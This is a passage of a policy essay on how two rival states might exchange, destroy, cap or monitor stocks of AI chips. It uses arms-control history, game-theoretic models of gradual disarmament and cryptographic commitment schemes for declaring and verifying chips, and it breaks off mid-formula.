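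The two sides can give up different things. In a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Foster)* to President Kennedy, William Foster discussed a Soviet plan that implied a larger percentage cut in long-range missiles and bombers for the United States than for the Soviet Union. He wrote that before considering even a modest difference, the United States should know whether the Soviet Union would take larger cuts in weapons it had more of, such as medium-range missiles, tanks and artillery. Similarly, State A could destroy more chips if State B cancelled a planned chip factory. This trade would cover both present stocks and future production, but the two sides would have to agree on how many existing chips a factory was worth.

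A state can also pay another to give up part of its stock. According to *Energy from Bombs*, American officials drew up a proposal in 1992 to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The resulting programme, "Megatons to Megawatts", eliminated 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium over two decades (Columbia University oral history, 2026). This was a large part of the stock, since the Soviet Union had produced more than 1,000 tonnes. Russia was willing to give it up partly because it needed the money. State A could likewise offer State B money for its chips, but a government that sees AI as vital to its security would probably set a very high price.

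Governments have sometimes skipped the bargaining and announced matching cuts. In January 1964 President Johnson said he would cut uranium production by 25% and close four plutonium reactors. In April he announced that he would cut plutonium production by a further 20% and uranium production by a further 40% over four years. By prior arrangement, the Soviet and British leaders announced reductions too. Nobody inspected the cuts, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted whether the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large reactors. Parallel announcements are quick and need no treaty, so two governments might use them to slow their chip purchases while they negotiate. They are a poor basis for destroying chips, because a state that kept its word could lose a great deal if the other broke its promise.

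### Destroying equal percentages

The American disarmament plan of 1962 called for equal percentage cuts in missiles, bombers and other major weapons at each stage. Such cuts leave the ratio between two stocks unchanged, and the Soviet Union, which had fewer long-range nuclear weapons, would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. It demanded that all nuclear delivery vehicles and foreign bases be removed at the outset, which the United States thought would leave the Soviet Union ahead in conventional forces.

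Moscow was willing to use percentages for some forces. In 1961 it proposed cutting foreign forces in Germany "by one third or some other accepted proportion", according to a volume of the same history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). The agency thought such schemes were meant to weaken NATO. Each government favoured equal percentage cuts in the forces where the result would suit it, and chip negotiators would probably do the same.

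Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a percentage of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He offers this as an answer to people who say a deal between the two countries would be too hard to verify. An inspector can watch workers destroy a chip and confirm that it will never run again. To check how a surviving chip is used, the inspector has to distinguish training a more capable model from ordinary work, and keep checking for as long as the chip exists.

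The history of arms control gives this argument some support. In 1962 the Soviet government, which let outsiders see very little, was willing to let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit declared factories, but it refused to let them search for hidden stocks or undeclared factories. A percentage cut makes such searches more important.

If State B halved its declared stock, inspectors would see it keep its promise, even though it still had all its hidden chips. A percentage agreement is therefore as uncertain as the estimates of total holdings, whereas an agreement on fixed amounts leaves each side to judge that uncertainty for itself.

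Under the capability trigger, neither government has to destroy anything today over a danger it may not yet believe in, and both have time to improve their estimates. But Greenblatt's proposal doesn't specify the capability level or the fraction of chips to be destroyed, and somebody would have to decide when a model had reached that level. The country that got there first could keep its best model secret or submit a weaker one for testing. The trigger would also give both sides advance warning, and a state that expected to lose half of its declared chips would have a strong reason to start hiding some.

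Waiting could also change who wants the deal. In 1964 the American military chiefs warned that the Soviet stock of fissile material would begin to catch up after 1965, and that a halt to production might then no longer favour the United States. A country whose lead is shrinking has reason to agree early, and its rival has reason to wait. If governments settled the percentage long before the trigger, one of them might no longer want to carry it out when the time came.

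### The cost of destroying useful machines

One objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that comparing chips to surplus warheads is misleading. Once a country has enough warheads for deterrence, another adds little to its security and nothing to its economy. In the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff*, an American government panel concluded that 25 to 50% of the 1963 nuclear stockpile would maintain a very substantial capacity to retaliate after an attack. The United States could in principle have given up much of the rest without losing its deterrent. There is no comparable number of chips beyond which the rest are surplus, because even an old chip can help to design a drug or forecast the weather.

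At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, replacing the 5 million H100-equivalents that State A would destroy in a 50% cut would cost between $80 billion and $90 billion. The companies that owned the chips would want compensation, and their customers would lose services they had paid for. Officials would have to defend the cut to voters, who might see working machines being shredded.

Greenblatt accepts much of the objection. He thinks a well-run comprehensive agreement that let both countries use their chips for safety research or ordinary business would probably be better than destroying the chips. His case for destruction is that such an agreement would be harder to verify, and that a cruder deal may be better than none. The better inspectors could check what chips are doing, the weaker this case is. If the special-purpose hardware that Harack and colleagues describe worked reliably,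 the main reason for destroying chips at declared sites would disappear.

Another reply is that nuclear material had civilian value too. The 500 tonnes of Russian uranium became fuel for power stations, and nobody concluded that arms reduction was a waste. But this example supports the other side at least as well. Technicians diluted the uranium until it could run a reactor but not make a bomb, and reversing the process would have required an enrichment plant. Nobody can dilute a chip in this way, because the same arithmetic helps a hospital read scans and trains a model. Engineers could remove the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one training run, but they could also put them back.

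Destroying many chips would also make the remaining ones more valuable, including any that a state had hidden. Readers of *Plan A* asked why the two countries did not dismantle the whole chip supply chain, including the machines that print the finest circuits. A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as the published plan or better, but he worried that it could give a real strategic advantage to a state with a secret project of 100,000 chips. Such a project would confer little advantage if there were still plenty of monitored compute.

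### Keeping the chips but restricting them

A milder exchange would move chips into data centres that both sides monitor. Each state would keep its chips and the income from them, but inspectors or verification hardware would check how they were used. The monitored sites in *Plan A* work this way. The state would lose some secrecy and the freedom to use those chips as it likes, but this is a much smaller loss than giving them up.

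Monitoring without reductions has met resistance before. In 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers that would not have required either side to destroy anything. The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that this would mean control "not over disarmament, but over armaments", and that the inspections could expose a country's whole defensive system. The United States also placed one of its shut-down reactors under international safeguards as an example, but the Soviet Union did not do the same. China could make Tsarapkin's argument about its data centres, and it would be hard to dismiss, because inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn how the other side builds its models.

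A state could leave this arrangement by expelling the inspectors and start training a forbidden model on the chips the same day, whereas a state that had destroyed its chips would first have to obtain new ones. The two sides could slow a breakout by putting the monitored sites in a third country, but they would then depend on that country to resist pressure from either of them.

Contributing chips to a shared pool would go further. The two states would hand some of their chips to a joint body, which would allocate computing time to agreed purposes such as medical research or testing the safety of AI models. They could contribute unequal amounts without revealing their totals, and the chips would stay useful. The nuclear parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a progress report in the Office of the Historian's collection, American officials still expected the agency to play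 an important part in safeguarding nuclear materials and distributing them for peaceful uses, but they noted that a number of states seemed unwilling to accept its safeguards or work through it. A chip pool might have the same trouble, since a company with a valuable project would rather run it on its own machines than submit it to a committee that includes its rivals. The state hosting the pool could also seize it.

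A replacement rule would leave existing chips in place and let a state install a new one only when it retired an old one. If inspectors could count every new chip and confirm every retirement, total compute would stop growing, whatever its size. This is a major advantage when neither side can see the other's full stock. State B would keep its 0.2 million hidden chips but could not lawfully add to them.

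The agreement would have to define replacement in H100-equivalents. If it counted chips one for one, a state could replace each A100 with an H100 and triple its computing power without breaking the rule. Johnson's proposed freeze dealt with a similar problem by covering both the "numbers and characteristics" of strategic weapons. Even a rule based on H100-equivalents would let a state swap old chips for new ones that did the same arithmetic with less electricity.

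*Bomber Disarmament* argued that a bomber freeze would probably lead to reductions, because replacing old bombers one by one would not be practical once factories had closed their production lines. Chip factories would stay open to supply replacements and other customers, so a chip freeze would be unlikely to lead to reductions on its own, and either side could break it as soon as it could take delivery of more chips. But it would be a severe restraint while it lasted. A state that had been adding one and a half times its existing stock each year could now add only as much as it retired. If State A retired 5% of its declared stock in a year, it could install 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 15 million.

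The forms of exchange compare as follows.

| Form of exchange | What each side must know beforehand | What each side loses | How easily a state can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying equal numbers | Which chips count and how to convert them; no totals | The same amount of compute, so a larger share of the smaller stock; probably the oldest chips first | By obtaining new chips, which may take only months if production continues |
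| Destroying unequal fixed amounts | Enough about the other's total to judge the terms; no shared figure | More chips for one side, perhaps in return for money or limits on factories | As above |
| Destroying equal percentages | Both totals, and more exactly for a deeper cut | The same share of each declared stock | As above |
| Contributing to a shared pool | The amounts, the location and who decides on use | Sole control of the contributed chips, but not all the benefit from them | Easily for the host state, and with difficulty for the other |
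| Moving chips to monitored data centres | Which chips are moving and what inspectors can detect | Some secrecy and freedom of use | Within hours or days, by expelling the inspectors |
| Allowing new chips only as replacements | The flow of new and retired chips; no totals | Growth in compute, but none of the existing stock | As soon as more chips arrive |

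## Calculating who gains when some chips are hidden

State B's 0.2 million hidden chips equal 5% of the stock it declares. They can give it almost no advantage or put it in the lead, depending on the form of exchange and how far the exchange proceeds. The calculations below use the invented figures, in millions of H100-equivalents, and are original unless a source is cited.

### Destroying equal numbers

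Suppose each state destroys 3. State A goes from 10 to 7 and State B from 4.2 to 1.2. The gap between them was 5.8 before the exchange and is still 5.8 afterwards. Write *A* for State A's stock, *D* for State B's declared stock, *h* for its hidden stock and *x* for the number each side destroys. Then

$$(A-x)-(D+h-x)=A-D-h.$$

The *x* cancels, so the exchange does not change the gap, however many chips State B has hidden. State A would believe its lead was 6 when it was really 5.8, but it could be sure that the exchange had not reduced that lead.

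The ratio of State A's chips to State B's, however, rises from about 2.4 to about 5.8. If they continued until State B had no declared chips left, State A would have 6 and State B 0.2, a ratio of 30 to 1. State B therefore has good reason to refuse or to stop early.

Equal exchange works better between equal rivals. Suppose that both states have 4, but State B declares only 3.8. If they exchange until State B's declared chips run out, each has 0.2 left. State B has gained no lead by hiding chips. However, State A now wrongly believes that only it has chips left, and might take risks because of this.

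### Whether the gap or the ratio matters

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the two measures in a general study of conflict. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives two formulas for a side's chance of winning a contest, or its share of the prize. With *a* and *b* as the two sides' resources, State B's chance is

$$\frac{b^{m}}{a^{m}+b^{m}}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{1}{1+e^{k(a-b)}}.$$

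The first formula depends only on the ratio of the two states' resources, and the second depends only on the difference. The constants *m* and *k* set how strongly an advantage in resources counts. Under the first formula with *m* equal to 1, an exchange of 3 each cuts State B's chance from 30% to 15%. Under the second, its chance stays the same for any value of *k*.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio of the two sides' resources to decide battles fought under nearly ideal conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide. He thought the difference between their resources was a better guide when the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side with no resources still has some chance under the difference formula, whereas under the ratio formula it loses everything to an opponent with any resources.

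He was not writing about computers, and neither formula fits AI exactly. The ratio formula is probably closer for a race to train the best model, because developers tend to improve their models by multiplying compute, not by adding a fixed amount. The difference formula may fit better if both states use their chips to run AI systems that attack and defend computer networks. If one defending chip can offset one attacking chip, the outcome depends on how many more chips one side has. The two governments could therefore sincerely disagree about whether an equal exchange was fair.

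In one extreme case, the larger force always wins. The Lanchester equations, an early mathematical model of combat, work this way once the forces are adjusted for fighting effectiveness. The outcome then depends only on which side is larger, and an equal exchange can't change that.

### Cutting by a percentage or to a cap

Now suppose that each state destroys 90% of its declared stock. State A keeps 1 and expects State B to keep 0.4, but State B really has 0.6, or 50% more than State A expected. If *f* is the fraction of declared chips that each side keeps, the excess is

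$$\text{excess}=\frac{h}{D\times f}=\frac{0.2}{4\times0.1}=50\%.$$

The declared stock is now a tenth of its former size, while the hidden stock has not grown. A 50% cut would have left an excess of only 10%, while a 99% cut would leave an excess of 500%.

One reply to Greenblatt's proposal makes the same point without the formula. If a state wants to destroy 90% of its rival's chips but fails to count 5% of them, the rival keeps roughly 10% plus 5% of its original stock, about 50% more than intended. Greenblatt's 5% margin may therefore be good enough for a 50% cut but is poor for a 90% cut. To keep State B from retaining over 10% more chips than intended, State A would have to be sure that State B was hiding no more than 200,000 chips before a 50% cut, 40,000 before a 90% cut, and 4,000 before a 99% cut.

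Nuclear disarmament raises the same problem. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, warned that uncertainties about stockpiles would become far more serious as states went from tens of thousands of warheads to hundreds and then to none. A hundred hidden warheads add 0.5% to a declared stock of 20,000, but 50% to a stock of 200. Fetter wanted states to start declaring and checking their stocks while the stocks were still large and errors mattered less.

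Deeper cuts also make each hidden chip more useful. Under Hirshleifer's ratio formula with *m* equal to 1, the hidden chips raise State B's chance from 28.6% to 29.6% before any cut, and from 28.6% to 37.5% after a 90% cut. A state therefore has more reason to hide chips if it expects deep cuts.

With a deep enough percentage cut, State B would even overtake State A. The two are level when

$$f=\frac{h}{A-D}=\frac{0.2}{6}\approx3.3\%,$$

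so any cut of more than about 96.7% would put State B ahead.

A cap takes away State A's lead at once. With a limit of 1 each, State A destroys 9 and State B destroys 3, but State B still has 1.2, counting its hidden chips. That is 20% above the limit, compared with 50% after the percentage cut, because the cap allows State B to keep more. But State A now has fewer chips than State B and may not know it. With a limit of 3 each, State B would have 3.2, about 7% above the limit.

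The results so far are as follows, along with those for two other forms of exchange.

| Exchange | State A | State B, declared | State B, actual | Actual gap | Actual ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Each destroys 3 | 7 | 1 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| A destroys 5, B destroys 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Each destroys 90% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Cap of 1 each | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
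| New chips only as replacements | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The replacement rule changes neither the gap nor the ratio between the two stocks, but it looks less neutral compared with what would have happened without it. If both stocks had grown 2.5-fold in a year, State A would have had 25 and State B 10.5, and the gap would have widened to 14.5. Freezing the gap at 5.8 is therefore a considerable concession by State A if the gap is what matters, but not if the ratio is, since equal growth would have left the ratio unchanged.

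Contributing chips to a shared pool leaves each state with as many under its sole control as destroying them would. If State A contributes 5 and State B contributes 2, State A has 5 left and State B has 2.2. But if State B hosted the pool and seized it, State B would have 9.2. Monitored data centres carry a similar risk. If each state moved 90% of its declared chips into them, State A would have 1 outside and State B would have 0.6, the same as after the percentage cut. If State B then expelled the inspectors, it would have 4.2 unmonitored chips to State A's 1 until State A did the same.

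### Setting an exchange rate to preserve the ratio

Since equal numbers hurt the smaller holder, the two states might agree that State A will destroy several chips for each one that State B destroys. To keep the true ratio constant, the rate has to equal that ratio:

$$\frac{A}{D+h}=\frac{10}{4.2}\approx2.38.$$

State A cannot calculate this rate without knowing *h*. From the declarations it would get a rate of 2.5, which is slightly too favorable to State B. The error hardly matters at first. After State B has destroyed 1 and State A 2.5, the ratio is 2.34. It falls to 2.1 after State B has destroyed 3, and to 1.7 after 3.6, which is the same result as the 90% cut. An exchange rate meant to preserve the ratio is equivalent to a percentage cut and depends just as much on the totals.

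State A could try to correct for the chips it suspects. If its intelligence service believed that State B had 4.2 in total, State A could insist that State B keep only a tenth of that, or 0.42, including the suspected 0.2. State B would then have to reduce its declared stock to 0.22. If State B had hidden nothing, it would have 0.22 instead of the 0.4 it was entitled to, a loss of 45%. An honest government would probably refuse, and it could not prove that the suspected 0.2 did not exist.

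Both sides would also have a motive to misstate State B's total. A lower total gives a higher exchange rate, so State B gains by understating it and State A by overstating it. If State A persuaded everyone that State B had 4.4, the rate would fall to 2.27. After State B had destroyed 3, the true ratio would be about 2.7, which is better for State A than the ratio at the start.

### Reducing in steps

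The calculations so far have compared the start of an exchange with its end, but each side also needs a reason to continue along the way. Deng and Conitzer (2017) study this problem formally in *Disarmament Games*. Two players take turns permanently giving up options in a game, and when one stops, they play with the options that remain. A sequence of reductions can hold if no player, at its turn, could guarantee itself more by stopping than it would get at the end.

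One of Deng and Conitzer's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of two parties who would both do well by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. If one player gave up the option to defect, the other would defect and get 4, so neither would go first. But the players can also lower the maximum probability with which they may defect. Deng and Conitzer suggest that this limit could represent how much of its resources a side devotes to some purpose.

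Suppose the first player lowers its limit from 1 to *p*. An opponent who stops there and defects can get

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times4=4-3p.$$

This is more than the 3 from full cooperation if *p* is below one-third. A first cut of more than two-thirds therefore gives the opponent a reason to quit, while a series of smaller cuts can bring both players almost to full cooperation.

The second study, *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018), is closer to an exchange of chips, because the players give up resources instead of options. In one example, each player has a weapon that adds 1 to its user's payoff and subtracts 2 from the opponent's. If both use their weapons in full, each ends up with −1. If one player scrapped its weapon entirely, the other would do best to keep its own. But if they take turns halving what they have left, both approach 0. Half is the most the first player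 can safely give up in one step. If it kept only a quarter, the other could stop and get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get from complete disarmament.

Gradual reduction need not be very slow. Four halvings would leave about 6% of the original stock. Deng and Conitzer prove that when players can remove any fraction of a resource, they can get as close as they like to any feasible result that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself at the start. The number of rounds rises only slowly as the required precision increases. For two players, Deng and Conitzer also give a quick way to find the smallest number of rounds.

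The problem is much harder when players have to remove whole items. Deciding whether any sequence of removals leads to a given result is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) shows that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a game contains a disarmament that is a safe Pareto improvement, its term for a change that leaves no player worse off. A stock of millions of chips is divisible enough for the easier case to apply, at least if the chips are alike, but a state with three irreplaceable chip factories would be closer to the harder case.

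States would still need to take small steps if they used payments in place of reductions. According to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players who promise payments to each other are also exposed if they commit too much at once. If State A paid State B to destroy chips, State A would have the same reason to pay in instalments.

All this depends on strong assumptions. Each player sees everything the other has and every reduction it makes, and nobody can rebuild. In the 2018 model, the values of different resources also add up. Deng and Conitzer leave imperfect observation and re-arming to later research. A good sequence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it, since refusing to disarm is always an equilibrium too. And if both sides know which step is the last, the player due to take it has no reason to. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by letting a public coin toss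 after each step decide whether the process ends, which few governments would accept.

Suppose that, in the halving example, one player secretly keeps 5% of its weapon while both reduce the rest to nothing. The honest player ends up with −0.1 and the cheat with +0.05, both far better than the −1 each would have had without disarmament. The honest player would regret the deal only if the other had hidden more than half. This fairly comforting result depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to the number of weapons used. If the ratio of the two stocks decided the contest instead, the player with the hidden 5% would win everything because the other would have nothing left.

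### New production during the exchange

The equal exchange leaves the gap unchanged only if nobody secretly adds chips during it. Suppose State B makes an undeclared 0.02 a month and the exchange takes a year. It gains 0.24, more than its original hidden stock. After an equal exchange of 3, it has 1.44 instead of 1.2, and State A's lead has shrunk to 5.56. After a 90% cut, it has 0.84, which is 110% more than the 0.4 State A expected.

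Finishing in three months would limit the secret production to 0.06. Moving quickly therefore reduces the risk from new chips, although smaller steps protect a state better if its partner stops halfway. A very cautious schedule could do more harm than good. If the two states cut 1% of what remained each week, they would need about 230 weeks to eliminate 90%. State B could secretly make more than 1 million H100-equivalents in that time, and would finish with about 1.7 against State A's 1.

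### Giving up the oldest chips first

Chips that a state was about to scrap anyway can also shift the gap. Suppose there are no new purchases and each state would have retired 5% of its declared stock within a year, or 0.5 for State A and 0.2 for State B. Without an agreement, they would then have had 9.5 and 4.0, a gap of 5.5. If each destroys 3, including the chips it was going to scrap, they have 7 and 1.2, a gap of 5.8. The exchange looked neutral on the day, but after a year State A's lead is 0.3 larger than it would have been without an agreement.

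Arms control proposals have differed on who should choose which weapons to give up. In December 1978 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote to President Carter that the superpowers could each dismantle between 2 and 10% of their missiles, bombers and other strategic delivery vehicles every year. FAS's *Letter to the President Outlines Disarmament Plan* (1978) would have let each side choose which of its own to dismantle. This is easy to negotiate, since the two sides have to agree on only one number, but it allows both to give up their worst equipment.

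Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that the superpowers disarm the way two children divide a cake fairly, with one cutting and the other choosing. According to Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, each superpower would give every weapon it owned a percentage value, with the values adding up to 100. The other side would then choose weapons worth, say, 1% of the total to be destroyed. After each round, both sides would recalculate their values and repeat the process.

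Applied to chips, the rule penalizes a state for misstating what they are worth. Suppose half of State A's 10 million H100-equivalents are in new chips and half in old ones. If State A values each half at 50%, State B can use its 1% to take 100,000 H100-equivalents of new chips. If State A values the new half at only 40%, hoping to make its old chips look more valuable, State B can take 125,000 with the same 1%.

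Salter's scheme works best when the two sides value things differently. One side may fear a missile suited to a surprise attack more than the other values owning it, so both sides welcome its removal. Chips leave less room for such bargains, because the ones most useful to their owner are often the ones its rival fears most. Some differences remain, since a company that mainly serves customers may be willing to give up the fast links between its chips, which may be exactly what the other government wants removed.

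The scheme also covers only the listed chips. Cutting 1% of the declared value leaves hidden chips untouched, so the excess grows as it would under any other percentage cut.

### Exchanging chips of unequal quality

The calculations have assumed that all H100-equivalents are equally useful. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, points out that many small chips do much less useful work than their raw computing power suggests, because of delays and memory limits. The real rivals' stocks may also differ in quality. David Feith argues in a text published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that China's compute is of lower quality than that of the United States and its allies.

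Hirshleifer notes that his formulas can allow for differences in effectiveness by multiplying each side's resources by a measure of how effective they are. Suppose State B's declared chips do only 70% as much useful work as State A's, although the agreement counts them as equal. In an exchange of 3 each, State A gives up 3 and State B gives up the equivalent of 2.1. State A's effective lead falls by 0.9, so the exchange changes the gap it was meant to preserve, even though both states destroyed every chip on the list.

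Percentage cuts are less sensitive to this problem. If all of State B's chips are equally poor, the discount reduces its declared and hidden capacity by the same proportion, so the excess after a 90% cut is still 50%. But State B would have reason to hide its best chips. If only the hidden chips were as good as State A's, State B would keep an effective 0.28 in declared chips and 0.2 in hidden ones, and the excess would be 71%.

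### What each form can guarantee

When states destroy fixed numbers of chips, inspectors can calculate the change in the gap between their holdings without knowing either total. If inspectors see State A destroy 5 chips and State B destroy 2, State A's lead falls by 3, whatever it was before. If both destroy the same number, the gap stays the same. These results hold however many chips are hidden, but they fail if a state secretly adds chips or if the agreed conversion is wrong. The calculation also does not show how large the gap is.

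A percentage cut preserves the ratio between declared stocks, but it roughly preserves the true ratio only while the hidden stock is small compared with what remains. A cap limits the level of declared chips, but the true level may be higher by the entire hidden stock. A replacement rule preserves the gap, the ratio and both levels, provided that neither side secretly adds chips, but it does not reveal any of these figures.

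State A could get a firmer guarantee on the ratio or the level if it had an upper limit on what State B might be hiding, even without knowing State B's exact total. If State A were confident that the hidden stock was no more than 0.3, it would know that State B had at most 1.3 under a cap of 1. After a 90% cut, State B would have at most 0.7, and State A's stock of 1 would be at least 1.4 times as large.

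## Declaring chips and proving that they have been given up

The guarantees of any exchange hold only if the chips each side gives up are genuine, in working order and actually taken out of use. Checking this takes five steps: each state declares its chips, inspectors identify the ones to be given up, inspectors test them, the owner takes them out of service, and both sides confirm the removal in writing. If the states divide the exchange into equal parts, or tranches, they repeat the last four steps for each tranche.

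The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) lists the documents that made this possible: an agreed database of missiles, a protocol on eliminating them and another on inspections.

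### The baseline declaration

A baseline declaration would need an entry for each chip, giving its maker, model, identifier, owner and location, and whether it is running, in storage or broken. It would also need a cut-off date, because companies move and replace chips all the time. The INF database covered a few thousand missiles belonging to two armed forces, whereas State A's declaration would have millions of entries from many private companies. The government would probably need a law to make them all report.

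A complete list would also help a rival plan sabotage, and the rival would keep it if the talks collapsed.

### Committing to a list before revealing it

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose avoiding this problem by having a state fix its whole declaration on the first day but reveal it piece by piece as the talks progress. They had North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full declaration of its nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea feared giving its enemy a list of targets. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already applied the idea to lists of warheads, which are more like lists of chips than lists of sites are.

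The scheme relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the message changes the hash completely. Nobody can feasibly recover a message from its hash or find two messages with the same hash.

Suppose State B's registry contains only four chips. For each chip, State B writes a record of its identifier, model, location and condition, and adds two long random numbers. State B picks the first number and keeps it secret so that State A cannot work out the record by hashing every plausible one and looking for a match. State A supplies the second number, which shows that State B produced the record after receiving that number.

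State B hashes the four records to get H₁ to H₄. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

$$H_{12}=\text{Hash}(H_1,H_2),\quad H_{34}=\text{Hash}(H_3,H_4),\quad R=\text{Hash}(H_{12},H_{34}).$$

This structure is called a Merkle tree. State B publishes only *R*, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

To reveal the third chip, State B hands over the chip's record, including both random numbers, along with H₄ and H₁₂. State A hashes the record to get H₃, combines that with H₄ to get H₃₄, and combines H₃₄ with H₁₂. If the final result is *R*, the record is the one State B committed to at the start. State A learns nothing about the other three chips. Even with 4 million records on the list, State B would need to supply only 22 hashes, about 700 bytes, to prove that any one of them was there.

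State B can also reveal a single record in stages. In an example from Philippe and colleagues, a state first discloses a storage site's location and type, and reveals the number of warheads only later, perhaps just before an inspection. With a chip registry, State B could likewise disclose the address of a data centre months before the models and numbers of chips inside.

To cheat, State B could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash and decide later which to show. With a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Even at one operation per attempt, all the world's AI chips as of April 2026 would need more than 500 million years to do this. A flaw in the hash function is a more realistic danger, and researchers have found one in an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining two functions, with each side choosing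 one it trusts, so that the commitment holds as long as either function is sound.

### What the commitment leaves open

State A can now be sure that State B has not altered its list since publishing *R*, but not that the list was complete, or even true. If State B leaves out its 0.2 million hidden chips, every record it opens will still match.

Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to find omissions. Their tree has an entry for every point on a map of the country, including the empty ones. With points about a mile apart, the tree for North Korea has 151,200 entries, though only 100 to 200 sites are expected. If the United States suspected a site, it would give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. If the entry listed a site, inspectors could wait until its turn came. If it listed nothing, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection. Philippe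 and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives a state good reason to declare everything from the start. Their argument is weaker for chips, which are easier to hide than missile bases.

A chip registry could use identifiers instead of map coordinates, with a place in the tree for every chip that a manufacturer had made. Suppose State A obtained a smuggler's invoices with the identifiers of 60 chips delivered to State B, and asked State B to open those 60 records. Hidden chips make up about 4.8% of State B's true stock. If the 60 were a fair sample, the chance that at least one was missing from the declaration would be

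$$1-\left(\frac{4.0}{4.2}\right)^{60}\approx 95\%.$$

The chips State A asks about might well not be a fair sample, since a careful state would hide chips that no foreigner had ever recorded. Asking about them would also reveal which invoices State A had read.

State B might prefer to open its tidiest records first. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, addresses this problem for missile silos. A state would commit to an encrypted declaration, and a public random number generator would then select silos. The state would have to show, under satellite observation, that those silos were empty. Inspectors could pick chip records the same way if State B agreed to give up control of the order.

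Publishing only *R* also conceals the total, which the two sides need for a percentage cut. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments like these with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Their system would let a state show that it was within a treaty's limits while keeping the details of its warheads secret. With a similar proof, State B could show that its records added up to 4 million H100-equivalents without revealing where any of the chips were, though the sum would cover only the chips on its list.

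The two states could deal with honest mistakes by making new commitments at regular intervals. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign each commitment and include a hash of the previous one, so that it cannot later disown or alter what it committed to. State B could then correct an error in its next declaration, and State A could see when it had done so. A hundred corrections would look suspicious just before an inspection but would mean little in an ordinary month.

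### Checking that a surrendered chip is genuine and works

Once the two sides have agreed which chips to give up, inspectors must check that the chips they are shown are the agreed ones. Serial numbers help, but people can copy or change them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers relabel chips before shipping them to China. A state could put a valuable chip's number on a cheap or broken one, hand over the substitute and keep the original.

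Many recent AI chips support a better check, called attestation. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that only it should hold, and the manufacturer keeps a list of matching public keys. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. An A100 relabelled as an H100 could not produce an H100's signature. Nvidia sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that uses attestation alongside an inventory of a customer's chips.

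Attestation is reliable only if the manufacturer's list is, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford, concludes that no single technique protects well enough against tampering with chips. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral bodies to carry them out. Inspectors could also X-ray some of the surrendered chips and compare them with samples bought on the open market.

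A genuine chip may still be broken or slower than its label claims, so the inspectors should make it do some work. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations. For *n* = 16,384,

$$2\times 16{,}384^{3}\approx 8.8\times10^{12}.$$

At full speed, an H100 would do this matrix multiplication a thousand times in about 9 seconds and an A100 in about 28, so the inspectors could easily tell them apart. They can check the answers on a laptop by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers, which takes thousands of times less work than repeating the calculation. They would also have to disconnect the chip from any network so that a faster machine elsewhere couldn't do the work. If the agreement counted memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, they would have to test that too.

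Time would be short. The INF Treaty's inspectors saw an average of two or three missiles destroyed a day. If State B gave up 2 million H100-equivalents in three months, to leave little time for secret production, it would have to surrender about 22,000 a day. Inspectors could read every identifier by machine but run the full test on only a sample. They would draw it at random after State B had sealed each batch. If a fraction *q* of the batch is defective, a sample of *s* chips misses every defective one with probability

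$$(1-q)^{s}.$$

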